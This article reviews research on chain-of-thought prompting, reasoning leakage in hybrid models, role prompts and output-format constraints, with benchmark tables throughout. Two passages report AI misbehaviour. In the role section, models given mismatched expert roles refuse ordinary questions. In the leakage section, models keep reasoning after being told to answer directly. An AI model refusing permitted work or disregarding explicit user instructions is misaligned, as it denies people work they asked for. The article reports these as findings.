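These losses depend on having to ration chain-of-thought. A more ordinary rule is to use chain-of-thought wherever it gains more than 5 points. Almost all the models gained far more than that, so the two methods led to different decisions for only 7% to 12% of the models, and deciding by the wrong one lost at most 1.6 points per model.

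The correction also failed on the fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. This benchmark was held back until all the other analyses were complete, to test whether the findings would carry over. Reversals appeared again, in 21% of pairs, but adjusting for w did not help, partly because many HotpotQA answers are long names that can pass 16 tokens without any reasoning. Only 20% of the long answers contained a reasoning step. A cutoff of 64 tokens was no better, because it missed 87% of the reasoning that did occur, most of which was brief. Chain-of-thought also barely matters on HotpotQA, with an average effect of +0.9 points against requested answers and −1.3 against forced ones, so small differences between the two methods are enough to reorder the models. Answer length is a good proxy for reasoning in mathematics, where answers are short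 and working is long, but a poor one elsewhere.

### Reasoning with the switch off

Switching off a reasoning mode closes only the separate channel, so a model can still write its working in the visible answer. Lei and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran six models with thinking off, or at its lowest setting in the case of Gemini 3 Flash, and used three measures:

- The Empty-Thinking Rate is the share of replies that contain a readable answer and nothing else of substance.
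- Question–Pre-answer Relevance is a similarity score between the question and the text before the answer, computed from numerical representations of both. It is zero if there is no such text.
- The Explicit Inference Rate is the share of replies in which a judge model, GPT-5.5, found an actual inference, such as a calculation or an elimination of options.

The last of these is closest to what an evaluator wants to measure, because it excludes filler and restatements of the question. Five human annotators agreed with the judge on 98.8% of a sample of 600 replies. The table gives the Explicit Inference Rate for a plain prompt and for one with an instruction to answer "directly without any reasoning".

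| Type of question | Plain prompt | Told not to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The plain prompt doesn't forbid working, so the first column shows only that switching thinking off doesn't prevent it. In the second column, the prompt clearly forbade working, but the models often included it anyway on open-ended questions. Where the instruction did work, accuracy on open-ended questions fell by about 15 points in the five models with thinking fully off, while accuracy on yes/no questions changed little.

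The three question types come from different benchmarks, which could also differ in difficulty. To rule out difficulty as the explanation, Lei and colleagues rewrote one set of multiple-choice questions with numeric answers into other formats and gave them to Qwen3-32B with thinking off. The model reasoned visibly in 87% of its replies to the original questions and in 90% when the options were removed. When it had to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, the rate fell to 37%, with almost the same accuracy. A benchmark's answer format therefore affects how much a model reasons in its direct answers, and results from multiple-choice tests may not carry over to questions with free answers.

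In ReasonLab, Preet and colleagues ran GPT-5 with a setting that requests no reasoning, but it still produced reasoning tokens on 18.2% of the questions, averaging 1,369 tokens on those questions. They therefore left GPT-5 out of their estimate of how much reasoning helps. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced no reasoning tokens under the same setting, and turning reasoning on raised their scores by 12.7 and 2.1 points, respectively. However, the token counts cover only the separate reasoning channel, and the limit of 4,096 tokens per reply left ample room to reason in the visible text. If Claude reasoned there more than GPT-5.4 did, this could account for part of the gap between their gains.

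Researchers have studied hybrid models from the Qwen3 family the most. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode. On problems from AIME, a hard US school mathematics competition, the hybrid wrote 4,062 tokens per answer and the older model 1,729. A judge model found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the non-thinking replies from three Qwen3 models. This is weaker evidence that reasoning leaks into the non-thinking mode than it seems, because the example prompt in the paper asks the model to "reason step by step". The older model also wrote far more than it needed to state a number, although it never used "wait" or "hmm", the words that Wang and colleagues counted as signs of reflection.

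Much of the same group later tried to separate the two modes by giving each its own set of internal layers (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *Path-Lock Expert* compares this design with ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B. In non-thinking mode on AIME, answers from the new design contained 0.35 reflective words each, compared with 6.0 under ordinary fine-tuning. They were also shorter (4,101 tokens compared with 8,665) and more accurate (44.7% compared with 35.3%). But at about four thousand tokens, they are still too long to count as the direct answers an evaluator needs.

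### Training can move reasoning into the non-thinking mode

Developers also train hybrid models with thinking off, hoping to get better answers with little compute. Part of the improvement appears to come from the models returning to their thinking-mode behavior. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in non-thinking mode. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, while its answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and the number of reflective words per answer rose from 1.3 to 13. The original model scored 74% with thinking on.

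Longer answers could also reflect new skill, so Zhu and colleagues intervened inside the model. Using only the original model, they identified a small component of its internal activity that differs between the two modes. Resetting this component to its original values in the trained 8B model removed 75% of the improvement. When they exaggerated the weight changes from training, the model began to write the marker that closes a block of thinking, even though it had never opened one. The marker appeared at the same point in the reply as it does in thinking mode.

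Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, found a similar result for three models and three training methods. They averaged the difference between a model's internal activity with thinking on and off, which gave them a direction in which to push the model. Pushing an untrained model toward its thinking mode reproduced 92% to 110% of the best gain from training. Pushing trained models back removed about half of their gains, whereas a push in a random direction did almost nothing. The leakage ratio, the share of a training gain that depends on this direction, was 42% to 79% for the nine trained versions that had both improved and moved toward thinking. The rest of the gain may be real improvement in direct answering, or leakage that a single direction doesn't capture.

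A hybrid model with its thinking off is therefore not a fixed baseline for prompt experiments. A newer version may gain less from a chain-of-thought instruction because training has taught it to reason in the visible answer without being told to.

### Forcing an answer changes more than reasoning

Forced answers don't fully solve the problem, because they can disrupt a model's replies in ways unrelated to reasoning. Lei and colleagues also began the reply for four of their models, with "The answer is" and an open box, but didn't cut the reply short. Compared with the plain prompt, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 32.8% on open-ended questions, from 77.7% to 59.9% on multiple choice and from 83.9% to 74.7% on yes/no questions. Some replies put working inside the box, left it empty, or gave one answer and then revised it. The scoring counted only the first box. Stopping the model after 16 tokens,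 as Ariel and colleagues did, leaves little room for working but doesn't make the imposed opening any more natural.

The yes/no questions give the clearest sign that imposing the opening of a reply disturbs the models' answers. On these questions, the instruction not to reason had already removed almost all visible reasoning, and accuracy remained at about 84%. Imposing the opening then lowered accuracy by another nine points. Since there was hardly any written reasoning left to remove, something else about the opening must have caused most of that drop.

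Forcing can also raise accuracy. On MATH-500, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 36.2% with requested answers and 50.7% with forced ones, even though it gave long answers to only 4% of the requests. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B usually replied to requests with a bare number, and forcing improved its score from 40.2% to 51.2%. Nobody has explained why an open answer box should make a bare answer more accurate. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B left out of the panel, 17% to 18% of pairs were still in reverse order, so the reversals don't depend on that model.

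Ariel and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of direct answer isolates the effect of reasoning. Neither can rule out computation inside the model that never becomes text. Someone who plans to ask a model for short answers should measure the gain against such requests, including any reasoning the model still writes. Forced answers are better for estimating the contribution of written reasoning itself, provided that the model still responds properly when forced.

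### Which published claims survive

Ariel and colleagues retested several older claims under both methods. To test the claim that larger models gain more from chain-of-thought, they used eight series of models, each released by one developer in several sizes, and counted the series in which the gain rose with size.

| Claim | Against requested answers | Against forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gain rises with size, GSM8K | 4 of 8 series | 3 of 8 series |
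| Gain rises with size, MATH-500 | 7 of 8 series | 4 of 8 series |
| Gain rises with size, BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 series | 8 of 8 series |
| Symbolic tasks gain more than language tasks, BIG-Bench Hard | by 14.5 points | by 18.2 points |

The finding that chain-of-thought helps mainly with symbolic tasks still holds. Kojima and colleagues' 2022 claim about model size holds on BIG-Bench Hard, but in mathematics, whether it holds depends on the method. Wei and colleagues' observation that chain-of-thought hurts small models rarely held under either method, since the smallest model lost accuracy in at most three of the eight series.

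The results are more consistent for general ability than for model size. On MATH-500, each additional point of direct-answer accuracy was associated with 1.07 more points of gain from reasoning when direct answers were forced, but only 0.03 more when they were requested. The difference was in the same direction on the other two benchmarks. Requesting direct answers therefore hides much of the advantage that stronger models get from reasoning, because many of those models still reason before they answer.

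This limits what we can conclude from the Wharton finding that chain-of-thought prompting helps models most when they don't reason unprompted. The finding relies on asking models to answer without reasoning, so it can't show that models that do reason unprompted need reasoning less. It is still useful as practical advice, since adding a chain-of-thought instruction brings little improvement in those models.

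The same distinction applies to ReasonLab's 4.6-point difference between non-reasoning and reasoning models, which is also based on the type of answer requested. The difference is still a fair estimate of what the instruction adds to that prompt. The near-zero effect in reasoning models doesn't mean reasoning is unnecessary for them, since they reasoned under both prompts. For non-reasoning models, 4.4 points may understate the value of reasoning if some of their direct answers already included reasoning steps. An evaluator could check this from the reply lengths.

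For flagship models whose reasoning can't be turned off, the evaluator can't get even that far without writing the start of the model's reply. When asked for an answer, such a model normally reasons first in the separate channel, which w doesn't measure.

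## Does a role description change accuracy?

Telling a model that it is an expert usually changes its accuracy very little on questions with checkable answers. Unsuitable roles can lower accuracy a lot, though some of the largest reported losses probably come from replies that the grading program could not parse. Most studies of roles (or "personas") tested only non-reasoning models, so there is little evidence on whether roles matter more for them than for reasoning models.

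### From the first large test to recent models

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on non-reasoning models from four families, using 2,410 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. Most of the roles were occupations, and the rest were relationships such as "mother" or "friend". No role did significantly better than a prompt with only the question, and some did worse. On two Qwen2.5 models, none of the roles changed accuracy significantly. Roles from the same field as the question beat roles from other fields by only about 0.4 points.

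Accuracy rose significantly when Zheng and colleagues picked the best of 162 roles for each question after seeing the results, but with that many attempts, some will succeed by luck. Their methods for choosing a role in advance mostly did little better than a random choice, and they concluded that the effects of roles may be largely random.

However, *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) found that personas changed results more than rewording the prompt did. It compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant", and the difference held in all seven models and on all five datasets. Some of those datasets covered beliefs and values, where a role ought to matter.

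A later study, *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), separated relevant roles from irrelevant ones. It tested nine non-reasoning models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, a matching expert role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. More specialized experts weren't reliably better. With very narrow roles, such as an expert in Minoan civilization for a question on that subject, Gemma-2-27B did significantly worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

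Giving the model irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, did more harm, lowering accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored each task by the detail that gave the worst result, which exaggerates the typical effect, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

The Wharton researchers who tested step-by-step instructions also tested role descriptions on six models and about 500 graduate-level questions. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online publication, expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy over a prompt without a role. Even a role that matched the subject, such as a physics expert for physics questions, made little difference. The published summary has no separate result for reasoning models.

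Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, had four models sort messages from economics experiments into categories. Changes in framing, of which the role was only one part, had no significant effect on GPT-5.4. They sometimes mattered in two Qwen 3.5 models, but the same change could help in one case and hurt in another. These results don't isolate the role's effect.

### Why picking the best role inflates the gain

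Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They combined expert roles with a chain-of-thought instruction in 20 non-reasoning models. On seven benchmarks, the combination beat both a plain prompt and the instruction alone in about two thirds of cases, once by 44 points.

But Khan and colleagues report only the best-scoring role and position in the prompt for each model and benchmark. For most models, they tried two predefined roles in three positions, which gave six prompts with a role and two without. If the eight scores differed only by chance, a prompt with a role would score highest 75% of the time, so the fact that one did two thirds of the time is not evidence that roles help.

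The 44-point gain is also doubtful. With the instruction alone, Gemma 3 12B scored 23.2% on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra questions with five options, where guessing would score 20%. Yet it solved 85% of the GSM8K problems with the same instruction. The low AQuA-RAT score is more likely to reflect the marking program misreading the model's multiple-choice answers than an inability to do algebra. The role may have helped mainly by changing how the model presented its answer.

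### A role phrase in ReasonLab

ReasonLab allows a cleaner comparison, because two of its prompts differ mainly by a short role phrase. One is the plain chain-of-thought prompt, and the other asks the model to reason "as a reliability engineer". Subtracting their accuracies gives the effect of the role:

> non-reasoning models: 52.52 − 52.68 = −0.16
>
> reasoning models: 70.33 − 70.69 = −0.36
>
> difference in effects: −0.16 − (−0.36) = +0.20

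All three figures are close to zero. For the reasoning models, Preet and colleagues report p-values comparing each prompt with the direct one, but these suggest that the role's effect is roughly between −1.5 and +0.8 points. This role is therefore unlikely to have a large benefit.

The weakness of this comparison is its choice of role. A reliability engineer studies how equipment fails, which suits the dataset on industrial sensors but not those on medicine, mathematics and physics. The results mostly show that a mismatched expert role does little harm when the prompt already tells the model to reason. The comparison doesn't test a medical role on medical questions, or any role without the reasoning instruction.

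### Matching experts in both kinds of model

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested matching roles on both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The two reasoning models are small Llama and Qwen models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The table gives MMLU accuracy with no role, with a matching expert role, and averaged over 12 roles.

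| Model | No role | Matching expert | Average role | Effect of matching expert (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Non-reasoning* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% | −2.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% | −1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% | −22.1 |
| *Reasoning* | | | | |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% | −2.6 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% | −18.2 |

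The matching expert role lowered accuracy in all five models. The average effect was −8.7 points in the non-reasoning models and −10.4 in the reasoning models, a difference of 1.7 points. This difference means little because one model in each group lost more than 15 points, while the others lost less than three.

The large losses may come from changes in the form of the replies rather than lost knowledge. With the matching expert role, Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.8% on the social science questions, down from 77.3%. Guessing would score 25%, since MMLU has four options. The score could fall that low if the role changed how the model presented its answers and the marking program missed correct ones. Hu and colleagues instead suggest that a role shifts the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. They found that long role descriptions reduced accuracy more than short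 ones, which fits their explanation, but longer descriptions could also disrupt the answer format more.

The reasoning models did better with a role on some open-ended tasks. On MT-Bench, where another model grades the answers from 1 to 10, R1-Llama's reasoning score rose from 5.35 to 6.35 with a matching expert role. An average role raised it almost as much, to 6.24, so expertise was probably not the cause. The baseline score has a stated uncertainty of 0.81, so the gain itself is uncertain.

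### Does reinforcement learning make models less sensitive to roles?

Reasoning models might respond less to roles because their training rewards correct answers, whatever the style. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 roles, including a mathematics expert, a kindergartener and someone "dumb". The paper's score is a model's accuracy under its worst role divided by its accuracy under its best, so a score of 1 means that the role makes no difference.

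Qwen3 models, whose training derives from reinforcement learning on checkable answers, generally scored higher than Llama and Gemma models. On MATH-500, for example, Qwen3-32B scored 0.97 and Llama 3.3 70B, which had no such training, scored 0.93. But on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Llama scored 0.71 and Qwen scored 0.67.

The Qwen3 models probably weren't using their thinking mode either. Qwen3-8B solved only about a quarter of the AIME problems, far below the 74% that Zhu and colleagues measured on a larger set with thinking on. So these results are weak evidence about how a role description affects a model that reasons at length before answering.

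A controlled experiment gives more direct evidence about the training. Oh and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, with and without roles in the training prompts, and then tested it on MATH-500:

| Training | Worst role | Best role | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.6% | 46.0% | 17.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without roles | 34.0% | 49.6% | 15.6 |
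| Reinforcement learning with varied roles | 41.0% | 48.6% | 7.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning barely narrowed the gap between roles, and on easy programming tasks the gap widened from 7.9 to 8.5 points. Adding roles to the training prompts had a much clearer effect on MATH-500. In a simplified mathematical model, that training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for every role. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time under one role and 50% under another, multiplying both odds by ten raises those rates to 81% and 91%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10.

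The experiment limited answers to 512 tokens during training, so it didn't produce a model that reasons at length. Still, it suggests that reinforcement learning on correct answers isn't enough to stop a role description from affecting a model's answers.

### Low-skill and mismatched roles

A role that implies ignorance lowers accuracy more consistently than an expert role raises it. In the Wharton study, asking models to respond like a toddler reduced accuracy in four of the six tested. In the tests by Oh and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B scored 67.5% on MATH-500 as someone "dumb", 71.8% as a mathematics expert and 72.6% as a carpenter, so the word "dumb" seems to have affected accuracy more than the claim of expertise did.

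Unsuitable occupations can cause much larger drops. Khan and colleagues compared their best expert role on AQuA-RAT with three other roles, all with a chain-of-thought instruction:

| Model | Best expert | Poet | Comedian | Politician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.0% | 37.0% | 68.9% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 20.1% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.5% | 3.9% | 40.6% | 31.5% |
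| Granite 3.2 8B | 60.6% | 39.0% | 42.9% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0% | 35.0% | 33.9% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.5% | 22.1% | 28.7% | 47.2% |

Gemma 2 scored 3.9% when given the role of a poet, far below the 20% expected from guessing. A model that had only become worse at algebra would still choose the right letter about a fifth of the time, so the model probably wrote replies with no readable answer, or with a stray letter that the scoring program mistook for one. Such replies would still be a problem for an application that needs a usable answer, but the score doesn't measure how well the model reasons in the role of a poet.

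Changing "expert" to "amateur" lowered accuracy in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark that Khan and colleagues tested. Deleting "expert" lowered it in 15 of the 18. Because they had picked the best-scoring expert prompt, almost any change would tend to look harmful.

### What roles change besides accuracy

Roles have clearer effects on a model's style and content than on its accuracy. Hu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to draft an email requesting feedback on a financial report. When given a writing role, the model added a subject line and asked specifically about the data analysis, the presentation and the conclusions. The grading model gave this version a 9, compared with 7 for the version without the role. These changes make the email more useful, but a test of factual accuracy wouldn't detect them.

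Roles can also change how often a model refuses. A "Safety Monitor" role raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. The two R1 models refused almost none of these requests with or without a role, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a lack of safety examples in their reasoning training. In the Wharton study, some models with the wrong expert role declined to answer ordinary questions because they lacked the expertise, sometimes in more than 10 of 25 attempts. These refusals can also lower a benchmark score.

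Reasoning training may weaken some of these effects. When Oh and colleagues told models to solve mathematics problems as a kindergartener, a judge model rated Llama-3.1-8B more childlike than Qwen3-32B in 50% of comparisons and less childlike in 33%. The two models differ in size and family as well as training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have varied the role in the same hybrid model with reasoning on and off. Khan and colleagues describe the interaction between roles and trained reasoning as unexplored. A good test would compare no role, a matching expert, a mismatched expert and a low-skill role in both modes, using several examples of each kind. It would also count refusals and unreadable replies separately from wrong answers.

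Such a test would need many questions. If adding a role changes whether the answer is correct on one question in ten, the 95% interval for the difference in effects between one model's two modes would be about ±1.3 points with ReasonLab's 4,348 questions. With GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, it would be about ±6 points, far too wide to detect effects as small as those in ReasonLab.

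## Do output-format requirements cost accuracy?

Requiring a particular output format often lowers the accuracy of open-weight models that run without a reasoning mode. On questions with checkable answers, most of the loss disappears when the same models reason first. Formats also affect how answers are graded, so adding or removing a format rule can change a model's score without changing how well it does the task.

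### A disputed warning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave five non-reasoning models the same questions with free-text answers and with answers in JSON or two similar formats, XML and YAML. The required structure had one field for the working and one for the answer, so the models still had room to reason. These are the GSM8K results for JSON, averaged over nine versions of the prompt:

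| Model | Free text | JSON | Effect (points) | JSON replies with parsing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | −0.1 | 0.03% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5% | 84.2% | −2.3 | not reported |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | −25.8 | 22.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | −27.3 | 0.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% | −63.1 | 60.1% |

Tam and colleagues concluded that parsing errors were not the main cause of the lost accuracy. That fits GPT-3.5, which lost 27 points with almost no parsing errors, but Claude's parsing error rate was nearly as large as its drop in accuracy. JSON itself wasn't the problem for either model, since Claude scored 87.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields.

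The order of the fields also affected accuracy. In JSON mode, a setting that makes a commercial service return valid JSON, GPT-3.5 always put its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. On a task of joining the last letters of several names, it scored 1.8%, compared with 56.7% in free text. But JSON mode helped on some classification tasks. Gemini's accuracy at choosing among 49 medical diagnoses rose from 41.6% to 84.9%, perhaps because the format restricted it to the permitted answers.

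In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt blamed the prompts. He works for .txt, which specializes in structured output, so he had an interest in the result. But he found a serious flaw in one of the JSON prompts, which told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming any fields. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored 1 to 4 points higher with a structured format than without one on all three reasoning tasks.

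Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced Kurt's results for Llama and then tested GPT-4o-mini. Structured and free-text answers scored about the same on GSM8K and on the letter task. On a task that requires tracking objects through a series of swaps, the model scored 95.1% with free text and 89.8% with an enforced JSON structure. When the prompt also included three worked examples, the gap grew to 27 points. Poor prompts therefore explain much of the original loss, but some of it remained with better prompts.

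*Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used causal analysis and found no effect of format on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. Format affected o3, a reasoning model, less than it affected GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. This was an early sign that reasoning models might respond differently, but the models may also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the result.

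### Asking for a format and enforcing it

An evaluator can ask for a format in the prompt or enforce it while the model writes. Enforcement usually relies on constrained decoding. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and constrained decoding masks the tokens that would break the format:

> constrained probability ∝ the model's probability × 1 if the token fits the format, or × 0 if it doesn't

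If a reply must be a JSON object, for example, the mask prevents the model from opening with "Let's". The mask guarantees valid syntax unless the reply is cut short, but it checks only the next token, so it can push the model into text it would otherwise rarely produce. Researchers had mostly blamed this distortion for the loss of accuracy and tried to correct it.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested whether the loss comes from the mask. It covered six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, four commercial models, and four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). The tasks were MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, 500 logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, and 500 writing assignments. Each model answered freely, then with a prompt that requested a format, and then with the same prompt plus constrained decoding. Comparing the first two conditions shows how much requesting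 a format lowers performance, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of enforcing it.

Lee and colleagues tested open-weight models with thinking off in 72 combinations of model, reasoning benchmark and format. They found a statistically significant effect in 39 of them. In 36 of those, the effect appeared when the prompt alone requested the format, and in the other three it came only from constrained decoding. Average accuracy fell 4.2 points, from 61.5% for free answers to 57.3%, when the prompt requested a format, and another 1.6 points, to 55.7%, when the decoder also enforced it. Most of the loss remained when the model was shown the exact grammar or examples of it.

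In some cases, enforcement reduced accuracy much more than these averages suggest. On MATH-500, enforcing JSON increased the loss from 6.8 to 12.7 points for Qwen3-32B and from 11.9 to 22.8 for SmolLM3-3B. The worst case was a commercial model, GPT-5.4 nano, which lost 2.7 points on MATH-500 when asked for XML and 59.4 when forced to produce it. It filled the answer field with placeholder text saying it would solve the problem. Enforcing JSON did not reduce this model's accuracy, so Lee and colleagues suspect that its training had prepared it only for JSON.

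Enforcing a format had similar effects on a more practical task. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compares a prompt alone with an enforced JSON structure in systems that turn customers' requests into orders. Enforcement changed the share of correct orders by −1.7 to +4.3 points across four models, and the only significant change was a rise from 0% to 2% in the weakest model.

### The same model with thinking off and on

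The best evidence on reasoning comes from running one model in both modes. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's free answers were 84.0% correct with thinking off and 91.9% with it on. Lee and colleagues then averaged the effect of the format requirements over the four formats and six ways of prompting for or enforcing them:

> thinking off: about −8 points
>
> thinking on: about +1 point
>
> difference in effects: −8 − (+1) = −9 points

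The negative sign means that the requirements hurt the non-thinking mode more.

Both modes use the same weights, questions, formats and marking, so differences in model age, size or developer can't explain this result, though they might in ReasonLab.

A ceiling effect can't explain the result either, because the thinking mode's accuracy could still fall even though it started closer to 100%. With thinking off, the model lost about 9% of its otherwise correct answers because of the formats. With thinking on, the same proportional loss would have lowered accuracy by about 8 points.

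The difference is also too large to be sampling noise. If we cautiously assume that a format changed whether the answer was correct on one in five questions in each mode, a single comparison with 500 questions would have a 95% interval of about ±5.5 points. Averaging over 24 combinations of format and prompt should narrow that interval.

The other open-weight models show much the same pattern. Each cell gives the average effect of the format requirements in points, first with thinking off, then on.

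| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −7 → 0 | −6 → −1 | −7 → +1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −8 → +1 | −5 → +2 | −11 → +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −5 → −2 | −2 → +2 | +3 → −1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −7 → 0 | −5 → +2 | −4 → −1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −10 → −3 | +3 → +3 | −6 → −1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −6 → 0 | −8 → +4 | +1 → +8 |

In 16 of the 18 comparisons, the effect was more favorable with thinking on. On MATH-500, the average difference in effects across the six models was −6.5 points.

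The results for GPQA Diamond and ZebraLogic are less reliable than those for mathematics. Lee and colleagues also let the models answer freely and then put the answer into the required format in a second call. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B scored 10 points higher this way than with its free answers on GPQA Diamond, and 9 points higher on ZebraLogic. Reformatting alone shouldn't make an answer more accurate, so many of the free answers were probably incomplete or unreadable. Replies were limited to 8,192 tokens, which long reasoning can use up. If these problems lowered the free answers' scores, the comparison could hide a real loss of accuracy from formatting. On MATH-500, the second call added only 2 points, so correcting for it would still leave a difference of about 7 points.

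When thinking was turned on, formatted answers became significantly less accurate in 11 of the 72 combinations, eight of them on ZebraLogic. The formats may have contributed little to these drops, because the accuracy of OLMo 3 7B's free answers to the same puzzles also fell, from 69.3% to 51.7%. The token limit is again a likely cause.

### Writing tasks and recent commercial models

Thinking helped much less with writing. A judge model scored Qwen3-8B's free-form writing at 51.5% with thinking off and 54.2% with it on. Asking for LaTeX lowered the scores by 13.7 points with thinking off and 11.9 with it on. To check whether the judge simply disliked LaTeX, Lee and colleagues removed the markup before judging. The losses were still 10.1 and 9.0 points, so the writing itself was worse. For GPT-5 nano, thinking increased the loss from 4.8 to 7.9 points.

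This makes sense if thinking helps by letting the model settle its answer before writing it. A model can copy a number or letter from its reasoning into any format, but it still has to compose a LaTeX essay sentence by sentence. With thinking off, writing freely and then converting the text reduced Qwen3-8B's loss from the format requirement from 13.7 to 6.1 points. The nine-point difference on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence about long written answers.

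Some commercial models lost no accuracy when a format was required, even with thinking off. Averaged over the three reasoning benchmarks, requesting a format raised accuracy by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points for both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, but lowered it by 5.2 points for the older GPT-5 nano. The gains were largest on ZebraLogic, where GPT-5.4 nano improved by 7 to 14 points depending on the format. Lee and colleagues read 100 of the cases in which GPT-5.4 nano was right only when it used the format. Most of its unformatted answers contained real reasoning errors, so the required structure seems to have helped the model work through the puzzle.

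A reasoning mode is therefore one way to avoid the accuracy loss, but some models avoid it without reasoning. Their developers may have trained them on structured output, though nobody outside the companies can confirm this. If an experiment compared older open-weight models without reasoning to recent commercial reasoning models, any advantage for the reasoning models might come from this training rather than from reasoning.

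### Finishing the reasoning first

Lee and colleagues attribute the difference between the modes to when the model reasons. With thinking off, a model reasons in its visible answer, where the format applies. They compared about 110,000 pairs of free and formatted answers. The formatted answer was shorter in 71% of pairs, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens. Among the questions where the format shortened or lengthened the reply most, over 40% of those answered correctly without the format were answered incorrectly with it.

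With thinking on, a model reasons before it writes the formatted answer, and the formats barely affected that reasoning. Models reasoned a similar amount about a question with and without a format, and at most 3% of the sentences in their reasoning mentioned anything to do with formatting.

The link between length and errors doesn't prove that shortening a reply causes errors. The two-call method is better evidence because it directly changes the order of the work. With thinking off, it reduced Qwen3-8B's average accuracy loss on MATH-500 from 8 points to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose doing this in a single reply. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, and constrained decoding starts there.

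Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, offers a related explanation, in which writing valid JSON and solving the problem compete for a model's limited capacity. A strong model could do both well, but a model near its limit would do worse on at least one. Fan tested four models on 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, another for a detailed analysis in prose, and a third for the same analysis in an elaborate JSON structure. The prose prompt separates the effect of JSON from that of longer instructions.

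| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | Elaborate JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |

Claude Haiku lost 36 points in Fan's test but none in *The Format Tax*, mostly because the conditions differed. Fan limited replies to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies reached that limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy rose to 84.0%, 4.7 points below its step-by-step score. Fan's JSON structure was also much more demanding than the one in *The Format Tax*, which needed only a reasoning field and an answer field. When Fan used JSON with a single reasoning field, Haiku lost nothing, even with the shorter limit.

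Running out of tokens can't explain GPT-4o-mini's accuracy loss, because none of its replies reached the token limit and quadrupling the limit barely helped. Letting the model reason freely before writing the JSON recovered 87% of the loss. This fits both explanations, since under each one the model does better if it can finish solving the problem before formatting the answer.

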